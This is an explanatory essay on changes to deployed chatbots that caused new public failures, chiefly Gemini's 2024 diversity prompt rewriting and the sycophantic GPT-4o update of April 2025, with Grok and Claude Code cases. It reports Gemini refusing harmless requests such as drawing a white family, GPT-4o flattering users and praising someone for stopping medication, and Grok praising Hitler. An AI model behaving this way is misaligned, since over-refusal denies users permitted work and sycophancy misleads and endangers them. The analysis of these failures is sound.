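# Fixes to deployed AI behaviour that caused new public failures

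## How a deployed chatbot is changed, and what counts as a fix that backfired

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok consists of a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next, and ordinary software around it. Companies keep changing both after release, often because someone has complained, for example that the answers are too long or that the pictures of successful people all show white men. A *fix* is a change a company makes to a deployed system to correct or prevent a known fault or complaint.

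Some fixes have caused new faults in front of millions of people. Engineers call it a *regression* when behaviour that was acceptable before a change is worse after it. People then tend to argue about how the company tested the change. A *narrow fix* is one that its makers designed and tested against the fault it targets, with little testing of other behaviour. *System-level review* means testing a change in the full product, together with the other changes, instructions and inputs that will be present in use.

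### Where a company can intervene

Training is the slowest way to change a chatbot and has the widest effect. A developer first trains a model to predict text, then uses *post-training* to turn it into an assistant with a particular manner and rules. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps of post-training. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then writes its own answers, the company scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. These scores are called *reward signals*. OpenAI uses many at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the result, so adding a signal that is useful by itself can still do harm by reducing the influence of an older one.

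OpenAI released five major updates of this kind to its model GPT-4o in about a year. Before each release, the company runs *offline evaluations*, which are fixed sets of test questions, and then an *A/B test*, in which a small share of users gets the new version and the company compares their behaviour or ratings with everyone else's. Post-training affects the model's answers everywhere it is used, sometimes more widely than anyone intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced an increase in metaphors about goblins to a reward signal for a single optional personality, though the habit had grown at nearly the same rate in answers without that personality. The company can undo a whole update easily by returning users to the previous version, called a *rollback*, which took about 24 hours for GPT-4o. Removing one habit while keeping the rest of an update is much harder. The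 next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training when OpenAI found the source of the goblin metaphors, and the company had to suppress them in its coding tool with a written instruction.

One quick way to change a deployed chatbot is to edit its *system prompt*, the text that the company places before every conversation to instruct the model. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Lucas Hansen of the AI-education nonprofit CivAI says that such an edit can alter behaviour quickly without a full update. OpenAI did this with the faulty GPT-4o, editing the prompt late on a Sunday night and starting the slower rollback on the Monday. Prompt edits have a narrower reach than training. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's prompt updates apply to Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps but not to the API, the interface through which other firms'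 software uses the model. Within a product, though, an instruction can affect behaviour it doesn't mention. In April 2026 Anthropic told Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep its messages short, and the quality of its code suffered. Anthropic deleted the line four days later, as *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* recounts, but identifying it as the cause was harder than deleting it.

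Image generators often use *prompt rewriting*, which automatically alters a user's request before it reaches the model that answers it. In DALL·E 3, an OpenAI image generator, ChatGPT expands a short request into a detailed description. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists further uses, such as removing the names of public figures and specifying attributes for people whom the user left undescribed. The previous version also had a fix for undescribed people. After its early users flagged biased images, OpenAI announced a technique in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* (July 2022) for requests like "firefighter" that mention no race or gender. Users became 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. That figure measures the fault OpenAI wanted to fix, and it would have been just as high if the technique had also altered the results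 of requests it should have left alone.

Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, found that DALL·E 3 expanded "a group of rich people" into a request beginning "A diverse group", but its expansion of "rich people" contained no similar wording. A rewriting rule immediately affects every request that triggers it, and the company can remove it just as quickly, but it doesn't change the underlying image model. Twenty requests for "a successful person", whose expanded versions didn't mention ethnicity, gender or age, produced twenty people who appeared to be young white men. OpenAI had warned in the system card that rewriting may change a prompt's meaning, and early versions sometimes added people to a scene.

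A less visible layer is the code that controls how much of the earlier conversation, and which posts and search results, go into the model's input. A change here takes effect as soon as the company ships it, and from outside it can look as if the model had changed. In March 2026 Anthropic began to clear old reasoning from Claude Code sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the software keep clearing it at every later turn, and Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Only users who returned to an idle session were affected, which is partly why Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Search can have a similar effect. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes how Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions when a user asked what it thought. xAI responded by editing the system prompt, which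 is a separate layer from search.

Finally, a company can change default settings, such as which model answers and how long it reasons first. This only requires changing a value, and it affects everyone who never opens the menu. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) puts the number of people using ChatGPT's default model in the hundreds of millions. When OpenAI released a later model, it automatically moved people who had selected "Latest" to the new version, according to its *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, and most users stayed on the lower setting even after the company added notices about it. Anthropic took five weeks to restore the old default, although doing so was technically trivial, because it first tried to make the choice more visible.

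### What counts as backfiring

A fix counts as having backfired only if the company made it to address an earlier fault or complaint, and evidence traces a new public failure to it. The three best-known cases all meet these conditions only roughly.

In February 2024 users showed that Google's Gemini app was drawing racially diverse German soldiers of the Second World War. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Google itself therefore identified the cause. The earlier fault is less certain. The feature was three weeks old and the tuning was part of its construction, so Google was guarding against a weakness familiar from other image generators. "Regression" is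 not strictly the right word, because the feature had no earlier, better-behaved version, but the case still counts as a fix that backfired because a fix can be preventive.

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT markedly more prone to *sycophancy*, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests. The update's purpose makes it a poor example of a fix that backfired. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the aim as a default personality that would feel more intuitive and effective, which is more a general improvement than a response to a particular complaint. The update also bundled several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment said only that each "may have played a part". One of the changes does look like a fix, because it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings,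 and a thumbs-down is a kind of complaint.

Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", according to Czopek (2025) in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, but it is debatable whether the chatbot had a fault to fix. The answer that had annoyed him was about right-wing violence in the United States, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* notes that multiple studies support it. In early July 2025 xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, Musk's social network. The timing suggests that the new instruction was responsible, but xAI said, in a statement reproduced on the website *Groks instructies*, that a code change had accidentally added a set of obsolete instructions to Grok's input. If that is right, the published edit did not cause the failure, and the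 episode is closer to an ordinary bug, though it brought back older instructions that were much like the edit.

Claude Code provides a less famous case that fits better than any of these. Users complained that it sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic lowered the default effort to fix this, and users then complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic accepted that the change had caused this.

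### Failures that look similar

A fix may leave the old fault in place without causing a new one. After X announced curbs on Grok's public output in early 2026, nine reporters tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). It still generated sexualised images of people, even when the reporters warned that the subjects did not consent. This failure is serious, but it isn't evidence about whether the curbs had side effects.

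Software bugs can also spoil a chatbot's answers when no one has tried to correct its behaviour. On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began producing nonsense. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes this to an optimisation that led to slightly wrong numbers at the step where the model picks its next word. In August and September 2025, the quality of Claude's answers dropped, which Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) attributes to unrelated bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that one of them affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A failure can be both a coding error and a side effect of an attempted improvement. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful, for example, was in a change that Anthropic had made to reduce delays.

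A chatbot can also be changed by an edit its company never approved. In May 2025 Grok started to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt and said someone had circumvented its review process, according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). If that account is accurate, the problem was who could edit the prompt, and better testing of fixes would not have prevented it. An episode from February of that year is harder to classify, because the edit was at least intended as a fix. An xAI employee had instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Czopek, an xAI engineer said that this colleague "thought it would help" and that the company reversed the edit once users pointed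 it out.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Much of what outsiders know comes from *post-mortems*, the companies' published accounts of what went wrong and why. There is often no substitute, because only the company has the training records and internal test results, and it chooses what to publish. Admissions that embarrass the company probably deserve the most trust. For example, OpenAI disclosed that some of its expert testers had found GPT-4o's behaviour slightly "off" and that it released the update anyway. An account deserves less trust when a company shifts the blame from a deliberate decision to an accident. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows chatbot prompts closely, noticed that one of the sentences xAI blamed for the July posts is missing from the prompt history the company had published. This is compatible with xAI's explanation about obsolete code, but it means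 outsiders can't check that explanation.

An *ablation* is more informative about causes. The tester removes one component, such as a line of a prompt, and measures the effect. Anthropic found the harmful length limit in Claude Code this way, when one test in a broader set showed a 3% drop. The result holds only for that component in that setup, because two instructions may do damage only together. Anthropic said the length limit had hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes.

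In a *replay test*, someone puts the same questions to old and new versions of a chatbot, or to the same version under old and new prompts, to see what changed. The New York Times did this with Grok, asking it 41 political questions under the system prompts xAI had used at different dates. If everything else stays the same, any difference in the answers beyond a chatbot's normal random variation must come from the prompt. But the test left out the context Grok normally works in, such as the thread of posts it is replying to, and xAI held that Grok's deference to hostile threads was central to the Hitler posts. The test can therefore show that prompt edits moved Grok's politics, but not what caused those posts. xAI reported re-running the original threads after its repair, but the results come from xAI alone.

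Comparing successive public versions of a chatbot requires no access to its prompts or code. The comparison can show that behaviour changed and by how much, but it gives only weak evidence of why, because a new version usually differs from the old one in many ways. OpenAI measured a 175% rise in ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" after GPT-5.1 came out, but found the cause only months later, by other means.

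Studies of users examine how a change affected the people who used the chatbot. Researchers may interview them, survey them or analyse what they write in public. This can reveal distress or loss that no offline evaluation measures. But people who post about a change are seldom typical of those who experienced it, and their reports give little evidence of which technical change was responsible.

In a controlled experiment, researchers make one change to a model, hold everything else constant and compare the result with an unaltered copy. Such experiments are the strongest evidence available on whether a narrow change can spread to unrelated behaviour. They show that a mechanism exists, but only evidence from Gemini or Grok can show whether the same mechanism affected that system on a particular day.

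## A company account: Gemini's image generator in February 2024

### The weakness Google was guarding against

When a request leaves something open, an image generator tends to fill the gap with whatever was most common in the captioned pictures it learned from. Researchers measure this effect with requests that mention no race or gender. Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes* (2023) describes a test in which the generator Stable Diffusion made 100 images from the phrase "a photo of the face of" plus a descriptor, such as an occupation or an emotion. Robertson's *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* reports that in a 2023 Washington Post investigation, "a productive person" produced only white and almost only male figures, while "a person at social services" produced what looked like people of colour. The second result exaggerates a real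 disparity so much that it reverses the facts, since 63% of American food stamp recipients were white, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024).

OpenAI had this problem two years before Google did, and one of its own fixes made it worse. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data of its image generator DALL·E 2. To check the effect, it trained two copies of an older generator, one on the filtered data and one on all of it. When asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew mostly men and the filtered copy drew almost only men. The filter had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%, probably in part because the original pictures showed women in sexualised contexts more often. OpenAI then gave more weight in training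 to the kinds of picture the filter had made rarer, which brought both changes down to about 1%. It could do this because it had compared the two copies on requests unrelated to sex or violence.

The remaining bias came from the original data, and OpenAI dealt with it outside the model, using a technique for people whom the prompt left undescribed. It announced the technique in a post dated July 18, 2022, reproduced in ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2*, and said only that it was applied "at the system level". Users soon worked out what this meant. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". A similar request produced a woman whose sign read "FEMALE". New Scientist concluded, in an article archived by the AI Incident Database, that DALL·E 2 was silently adding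 words to the end of requests.

By October 2023, when it released DALL·E 3, OpenAI was testing whether its system added race and gender to the requests that should have them. In one of the mistakes it published, an early version was asked for a palace of tiny potato kings and added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to the potato citizens. OpenAI also found that a second rewriting step, using the language model GPT-4, raised its score for handling such requests from 64.0 to 75.3, though the scores are meaningful only for comparing versions. It released the product without that step because of the extra delay and complexity. These findings were public four months before Google launched its own feature.

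### One rule, two requests

Gemini's chatbot passed requests for pictures to a separate image model, Imagen 2. In a system built like this, prompt rewriting for diversity works roughly as follows:

1. The user asks for a picture in the chat, and the language model recognises the request as one for an image.
2. A language model expands the request into one or more detailed descriptions. Its instructions tell it to add an ethnicity or gender where people appear.
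3. The image model draws each description. It receives only the rewritten text, so an added word has the same force as one the user typed.
4. Filters check the pictures, and the app displays those that pass.

If the instruction is to make four pictures and pick an ethnicity for each at random from a list of five, one of which is "white", then a user who types "a football player" causes the image model to receive prompts such as "a South Asian football player" and "a white football player". The chance that all four players are white is (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625, so the user almost always sees a range of people. Raghavan gave football players as an example of a request where people may well want a range.

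The next user types "a German soldier in 1943". The same instruction changes this to "a Black German soldier in 1943" or "an East Asian German soldier in 1943", and there is again a 624 in 625 chance that at least one of the four will not be white. The German army was almost entirely white, so the result is an error, even though the rule worked as written. A test that only counted how often a range of people appeared would give both requests the same high score.

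The condition OpenAI published for DALL·E 2 doesn't solve this, because it exempts requests that specify race or gender, and "a German soldier in 1943" specifies neither. Distinguishing the two requests requires knowledge about the German army. A system with a conditional rule would have to check whether the request names a period, place, institution or event, and then consider who belonged to it. The language model that rewrote the requests could probably have answered a direct question about the German army, so it may have lacked an instruction to use that information. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) suggested a similar fix, in which Google would tell the system not to insert diversity when a request involves a historical subject.

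An exception for history would help with the soldiers, but it is too narrow. Baum and Villasenor mention present-day street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo, which should not have the same mix of people. Other requests have no settled answer. Critics mocked Gemini for drawing a Black pope, but the Anchorage Daily News notes that several cardinals then considered contenders for the papacy were Black Africans. Whether the picture was wrong depends on whether the user wanted a pope from history or a possible one.

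McKay's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* describes a different approach by Adobe, whose generator favours ethnicities common in the region given in the user's profile unless the request specifies one. This may suit the football player better than a random draw, but it would not help with the German soldier, because the user's region has no bearing on who served in 1943. Researchers have since measured in controlled experiments how much diversity instructions reduce historical accuracy.

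### From launch to pause

Google added image generation to its chatbot, then called Bard, on February 1, 2024, according to the date on its announcement *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). The main announcement, *Bard’s latest updates*, listed safeguards against violent, offensive and sexual images and against pictures of named people, but didn't mention any adjustment for diversity.

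Complaints spread widely in the third week of February. A former Google employee posted Gemini's results for requests such as "a Swedish woman", which seemed to show mostly or only people of colour. Others then requested images of the Founding Fathers, Vikings, popes and German soldiers. On Wednesday, February 21, Google apologised for inaccuracies in historical images. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, said the company would adjust it for historical contexts but would keep aiming for variety in its responses to open-ended requests. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people the next morning (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Raghavan's explanation followed on February 23.

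Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told a conference in Barcelona on February 26 that he hoped to have the feature back within a few weeks. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024) quotes him as saying that Google had applied a well-intended feature "too bluntly". On the evening of February 27, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to staff that some of Gemini's answers had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable". Google confirmed the memo, which Albergotti's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024) printed in full. Google did not announce the return of images of people until August 28, according to 9to5Google (2024), and at first only for paying subscribers writing in English.

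It is hard to say how often Gemini made these mistakes, because people posted the strangest pictures they could get and nobody outside Google published a failure rate. Before the pause, a Washington Post reporter asked for a beautiful woman, a handsome man, an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple, and Gemini produced white people for all of them. On February 21 Robertson got almost exclusively white men for "the Founding Fathers", but for "a US senator from the 1800s" he got what appeared to be Black and Native American women, although no woman entered the Senate until 1922. So Gemini can't have applied the simple rule of the worked example to every request. Perhaps only certain wordings triggered the rewriting, as Baum and Villasenor found with DALL·E 3, or perhaps Google was already changing the system that day.

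### Two faults, both from caution

Besides the tuning for a range of people, Raghavan described a second fault in his post. He wrote that over time the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

In users' tests, Gemini fulfilled the request "Generate a glamour shot of a [ethnicity or nationality] couple" for Chinese, Jewish and South African couples but not for white ones, according to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* describes a screenshot in which Gemini declined to draw a white family, stating that it could not generate images specifying ethnicity or race, and then drew a Black family on request.

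Rewriting requests, as in the worked example, doesn't explain these refusals. A request for "a white family" specifies a race, so a rule like OpenAI's would leave it alone, and a cruder rule would produce an odd picture, not a refusal. The refusals must have come from some other safeguard, either in the chatbot's training or in its instructions. Raghavan doesn't identify it or explain what "over time" means. If he meant the three weeks after launch, the refusals were strictly a regression, because Gemini had begun rejecting requests it once accepted. Users' reports can't settle this. Robertson found that the desktop version refused to draw Nazi-era German soldiers on the same day that the mobile app still drew them for a colleague. By then Google had promised immediate repairs, and a hurried block on certain subjects would have looked much like the fault Raghavan describes.

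### What Google confirmed and what users inferred

Google has confirmed what its tuning was meant to do and what was wrong with it, but "tuning" could mean further training of a model, written instructions or a way of selecting finished pictures. Google declined to answer the Washington Post's questions about the cause.

Most press accounts nevertheless describe prompt rewriting as the mechanism. The earliest evidence was a LinkedIn post by Peter Gostev, an AI specialist, about two weeks before the pause. According to McKay, Gostev had found a request that made Gemini reveal the text it submitted for image generation, and the altered requests mentioned different ethnicities. Others got similar results during the uproar. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet hostile to Google, reported in *Just When You Think the Google Gemini AI Story* that one user asked for a leprechaun, and Gemini's output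 then explained that it had added words such as "diverse", "South Asian" or "non-binary" to the request.

A chatbot's description of its own workings is weak evidence. Language models produce plausible explanations whether or not they are true, and by February 21 the theory of hidden diversity prompts had spread widely on X. Zhang's test of DALL·E 2 was much stronger evidence because the added word appeared in the picture itself, so the result didn't depend on the program's account. Gostev's report at least predates the controversy. Gemini's captions also provide some evidence, since they described its pictures of 19th-century senators as "diverse", a word the user had not typed.

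Margaret Mitchell, former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, suggested two possible mechanisms to the Washington Post (republished by Anchorage Daily News). Google might have been adding terms to requests, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or it might have generated, say, ten pictures, ranked those with darker-skinned people higher and displayed the top four. The second mechanism doesn't explain the soldiers well, because ranking can only promote pictures the model has already generated, and without added terms an image model would seldom generate a Black or Asian soldier in German uniform.

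The most detailed description comes from anonymous employees quoted in Solana's article *Google's Culture of Fear*. It appeared in Pirate Wires, an outlet openly contemptuous of Google's diversity policies. The employees said the chatbot sent image requests to a smaller language model used only to rewrite them, which Google had trained on examples that a third model wrote under pages of diversity instructions. A request for an auto mechanic became several requests, including one for "an Asian auto mechanic in overalls laughing" and one for an African American woman holding a wrench. If they were right, "tuning" and "rewriting" are both accurate, because Google had tuned a model to rewrite. The outlet's hostility is a reason to distrust its judgements more than its technical details, which fit the pictures and the practice OpenAI had already documented. Gemini very likely rewrote requests,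 but the exact instructions, and whether they contained any exception for history, remain unknown.

### Politics, haste or oversight

Some critics thought the pictures reflected the politics of Google's staff. Quillette's *Google and the Gemini Debacle* (2024) argues that the company had deliberately engineered the system and that its culture discouraged employees from raising politically awkward problems. Solana's sources said the team had received a warning about "overdiversification" before the launch. Stratechery, a technology business newsletter, argued that Google was, at best, so timid that it was willing to distort information to avoid criticism.

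Others blamed the schedule. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer in *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* that the problem could be solved with a lot of work, but that the people at Google probably lacked the time and resources to do it. Albergotti also thought that competition had forced Google to speed up, but he attributed the failure itself to technical errors in the guardrails around the model. Google's own position was similar. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said the cause was "mostly due to not thorough testing", as quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*.

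These explanations are compatible, since a company can choose a goal for political reasons, pursue it in a hurry and forget to test it on historical scenes. Brin's remark is believable because it embarrasses Google, but it doesn't explain why the testing was poor. The team would have tested too little whether it ran out of time or its members were afraid to try prompts such as "German soldier".

Meta's image generator also drew racially diverse Founding Fathers, as Baum and Villasenor mention, which counts against an explanation specific to Google. Ars Technica had noticed a similar insertion of diversity terms in Meta's generator in December 2023. OpenAI's potato kings came from the same kind of error, in which a rewriting step added human attributes where they didn't belong, but they had no political content. This weakens a reply critics could make, that Meta's staff have much the same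 politics as Google's.

The selective refusals are harder to explain as an oversight about history, since "a white family" is not a historical request. They show that Gemini treated white people differently, but not that anyone intended it to. A model trained to be wary of racist material might have learned to associate requests for white people with it. Gemini's text answers also drew complaints, notably when it would not say whether Musk or Hitler had done more harm to society. Rewriting image requests can't have caused the problems with text answers. According to Quartz, Brin said that Google did not know why Gemini "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it.

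While the feature was still running, outsiders could have learned more by asking for images of historical groups that were not white, such as samurai. A rule applied regardless of history would have produced white and Black samurai about as readily as Black German soldiers. If the samurai had all been Japanese, the rule must have been aimed at white people in particular. That would not have proved hostility, because engineers trying to correct a surplus of white faces might have written such a rule without thinking further.

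Google's internal records would be more decisive. If the test requests contained no historical scenes, the failure was an oversight. If testers reported the soldiers and managers delayed the fix to meet a launch date, haste is the better explanation. The cultural explanation needs evidence that people noticed and kept quiet, or that managers saw the pictures and found them acceptable. In June 2024, three Republican senators, Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and J.D. Vance, wrote to Pichai asking whether Google had known about the problems before release and which decisions had led to them (Office of Senator Lummis, 2024). For now, the only evidence that Google knew is Solana's report of a warning, and his sources are anonymous.

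### What Google changed

In his memo, Pichai promised structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch procedures, stronger evaluations and more *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. He did not give a technical cause, but the promise of better launch procedures suggests that Google thought the fault lay partly in how it had approved the feature.

When images of people returned in August, Google's *New in Gemini* said the company had made technical improvements and improved its evaluation sets, red-teaming and product principles. The feature now used a new image model, Imagen 3, and would not produce photorealistic images of identifiable people or any depictions of minors. The announcement did not mention prompt rewriting or historical requests, or give any test results. Because Google changed the model, the tests and the limits together, users who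 got a plausible German soldier afterwards could not tell which change was responsible.

During the uproar, The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024) reported that the programmer John Carmack had called for companies to publish the instructions and filters that guide their models. Publishing Gemini's instructions would have shown at once whether they made an exception for history. Google has since moved to image models of a different design, so tests of its current products would reveal little about the system that drew the soldiers. One of the newer models, Nano Banana, builds a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot writes text, according to a comparison Willison quoted in November 2025.

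## A company account: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Google has published little about how it tested Gemini's image generator before launch. OpenAI published more about its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It released a short explanation on April 29 and a much longer one on May 2, in which it described its checks one by one and called the launch a mistake. Seven months later, the New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) broadly matches OpenAI's account but differs on some points that affect how far to believe the company's explanation.

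### From release to rollback

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each in a slightly different way. They gave the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety to some users in A/B tests. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, which the company called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had improved GPT-4o's intelligence and personality. OpenAI later admitted that it had expected the change to be fairly subtle and had said too little about it in the release notes. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They made the emergency prompt edit that night and began the rollback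 on Monday, April 28, working slowly to avoid causing new problems. The faulty version was the default for about four days in a product that OpenAI said 500 million people used each week.

Users had been posting screenshots since the release. VentureBeat (2025) reported that when one user asked about a joke business selling "shit on a stick", ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. Another user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a reply that appeared to reassure someone who had saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats.

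Other answers were more worrying. In one screenshot, ChatGPT seemed to tell a user that it was proud of them for coming off their medication. When a user pretended to have paranoid delusions, it praised their clarity and self-trust. Another user posted an answer that they called an "open endorsement" of ideas related to terrorism. OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

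Several of these users were trying to provoke a bad answer, and people share the worst results they get. The screenshots show that the new version could respond this way, but not how often it did or whether the previous version would have answered differently. OpenAI's statement that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic is better evidence of a regression, because the company could compare the two versions and had no reason to exaggerate.

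### How a useful signal can do harm

According to OpenAI, the changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial. The company believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI hasn't said what that signal measures or how much weight it had.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into the soggy cereal café. A candid answer warns that few people would pay for it, and a flattering answer calls it a brilliant idea. The primary signal, P, gives the candid answer 0.9 and the flattering one 0.6. A new thumbs-up signal, T, which scores answers by how much users tend to like them, gives the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. Another new component, M, also happens to favour agreeable answers, and gives the candid answer 0.4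 and the flattering one 0.8. The total reward is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its weight.

| Total reward (invented numbers) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| P + 0.5 × T | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| P + 0.5 × M | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| P + 0.5 × T + 0.5 × M | 1.35 | 1.45 |
| P + 1 × T | 1.40 | 1.50 |

With P alone, the candid answer leads by 0.3. Adding T at half weight gives the flattering answer 0.2 more than the candid one, which cuts the lead to 0.1. Adding M instead has the same effect, so an engineer who tested either change separately would still find the candid answer ahead. Adding both gives the flattering answer 0.4 more, and it leads by 0.1. The thumbs-up signal T can also reverse the ranking by itself if its weight exceeds 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75, because each unit of weight gives the flattering answer 0.4 more than the candid one.

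P still scores the candid answer higher by the same margin as before, so an engineer who inspected only that signal would find nothing wrong. But training responds repeatedly to the total score, so even a small advantage for flattering answers can substantially change a model's manner.

M is the least realistic part of the example. OpenAI has not said that memory or fresher data acted through the rewards. Memory could instead act when the model answers, by giving it more information about what the user already believes. The company said only that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases and that it had no evidence of a broad effect. It didn't explain how fresher data could make a chatbot more flattering, and the mechanism isn't obvious.

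### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI put the update through offline evaluations, safety evaluations, hands-on testing by its own experts and a small A/B test, but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy.

The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The omission is surprising because OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already had a section on avoiding sycophancy, as an expert quoted by Fortune (2025) pointed out. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

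Would such a test have caught the fault? Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, raised this question on May 8, writing as sjadler (2025), in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*. He thought OpenAI should certainly have had tests for sycophancy, but that their absence was only part of the story. The answer probably depends on which test the company had chosen. Syco-bench, a benchmark by the developer Tim Duffy, has four:

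- whether a model sides with the user against a friend in an argument,
- whether its position shifts towards the user's,
- whether it rates an idea more highly when the user is the author,
- whether it plays along with delusional statements.

Models' results on the four sycophancy tests are only weakly related. Either sycophancy is several fairly separate habits, or some of the tests don't measure it well. Either way, a company could release a chatbot that passes one of the tests but still tells people to stop taking their medication.

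A good test must also distinguish flattery from agreement with someone who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge first whether the user's claim was valid and then whether the reply should have challenged it. Their automatic grader matched the majority of human labellers on 275 of 299 examples. So sycophancy can be measured automatically, but it takes more work than counting how often a chatbot agrees.

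The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone seeking help with an attack. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. Neither set of tests did much to cover users who meant no harm but had a foolish plan. The company had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release. It reserved adversarial testing by outsiders for frontier models and risky new products, and it considered this update a small one.

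The A/B test was a poor check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used in training. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattery, the test would have counted the flattery as a success, and a larger sample would not have fixed this. Choosing HH from a handful of candidates probably made the problem worse. Even if every candidate had been trained in the same way, picking the one that users liked best and returned to most often would tend to favour the most ingratiating.

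Test users liked a version that the public then ridiculed, possibly because a compliment can be pleasant once and irritating by the tenth time. OpenAI admitted that it had focused on short-term feedback without fully considering how people's interactions develop. The people who complained may also have been unusual. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said in a Reddit Q&A that some users had appreciated the outgoing, emoji-rich personality. Perhaps the A/B test correctly measured what most people enjoyed, and the error was to treat enjoyment as proof that the answers were good.

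Only the hands-on testing picked up the fault, and the two accounts differ on how clearly staff identified it. OpenAI said that some testers felt the model was slightly off, that they were more concerned about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. A member of Jang's team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which the article places before the launch. If that is right, staff had identified the problem by name, and "slightly off" is a rather mild description of their warning. OpenAI's statement could still be literally true if these discussions never reached the formal test reports. The company acknowledged that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

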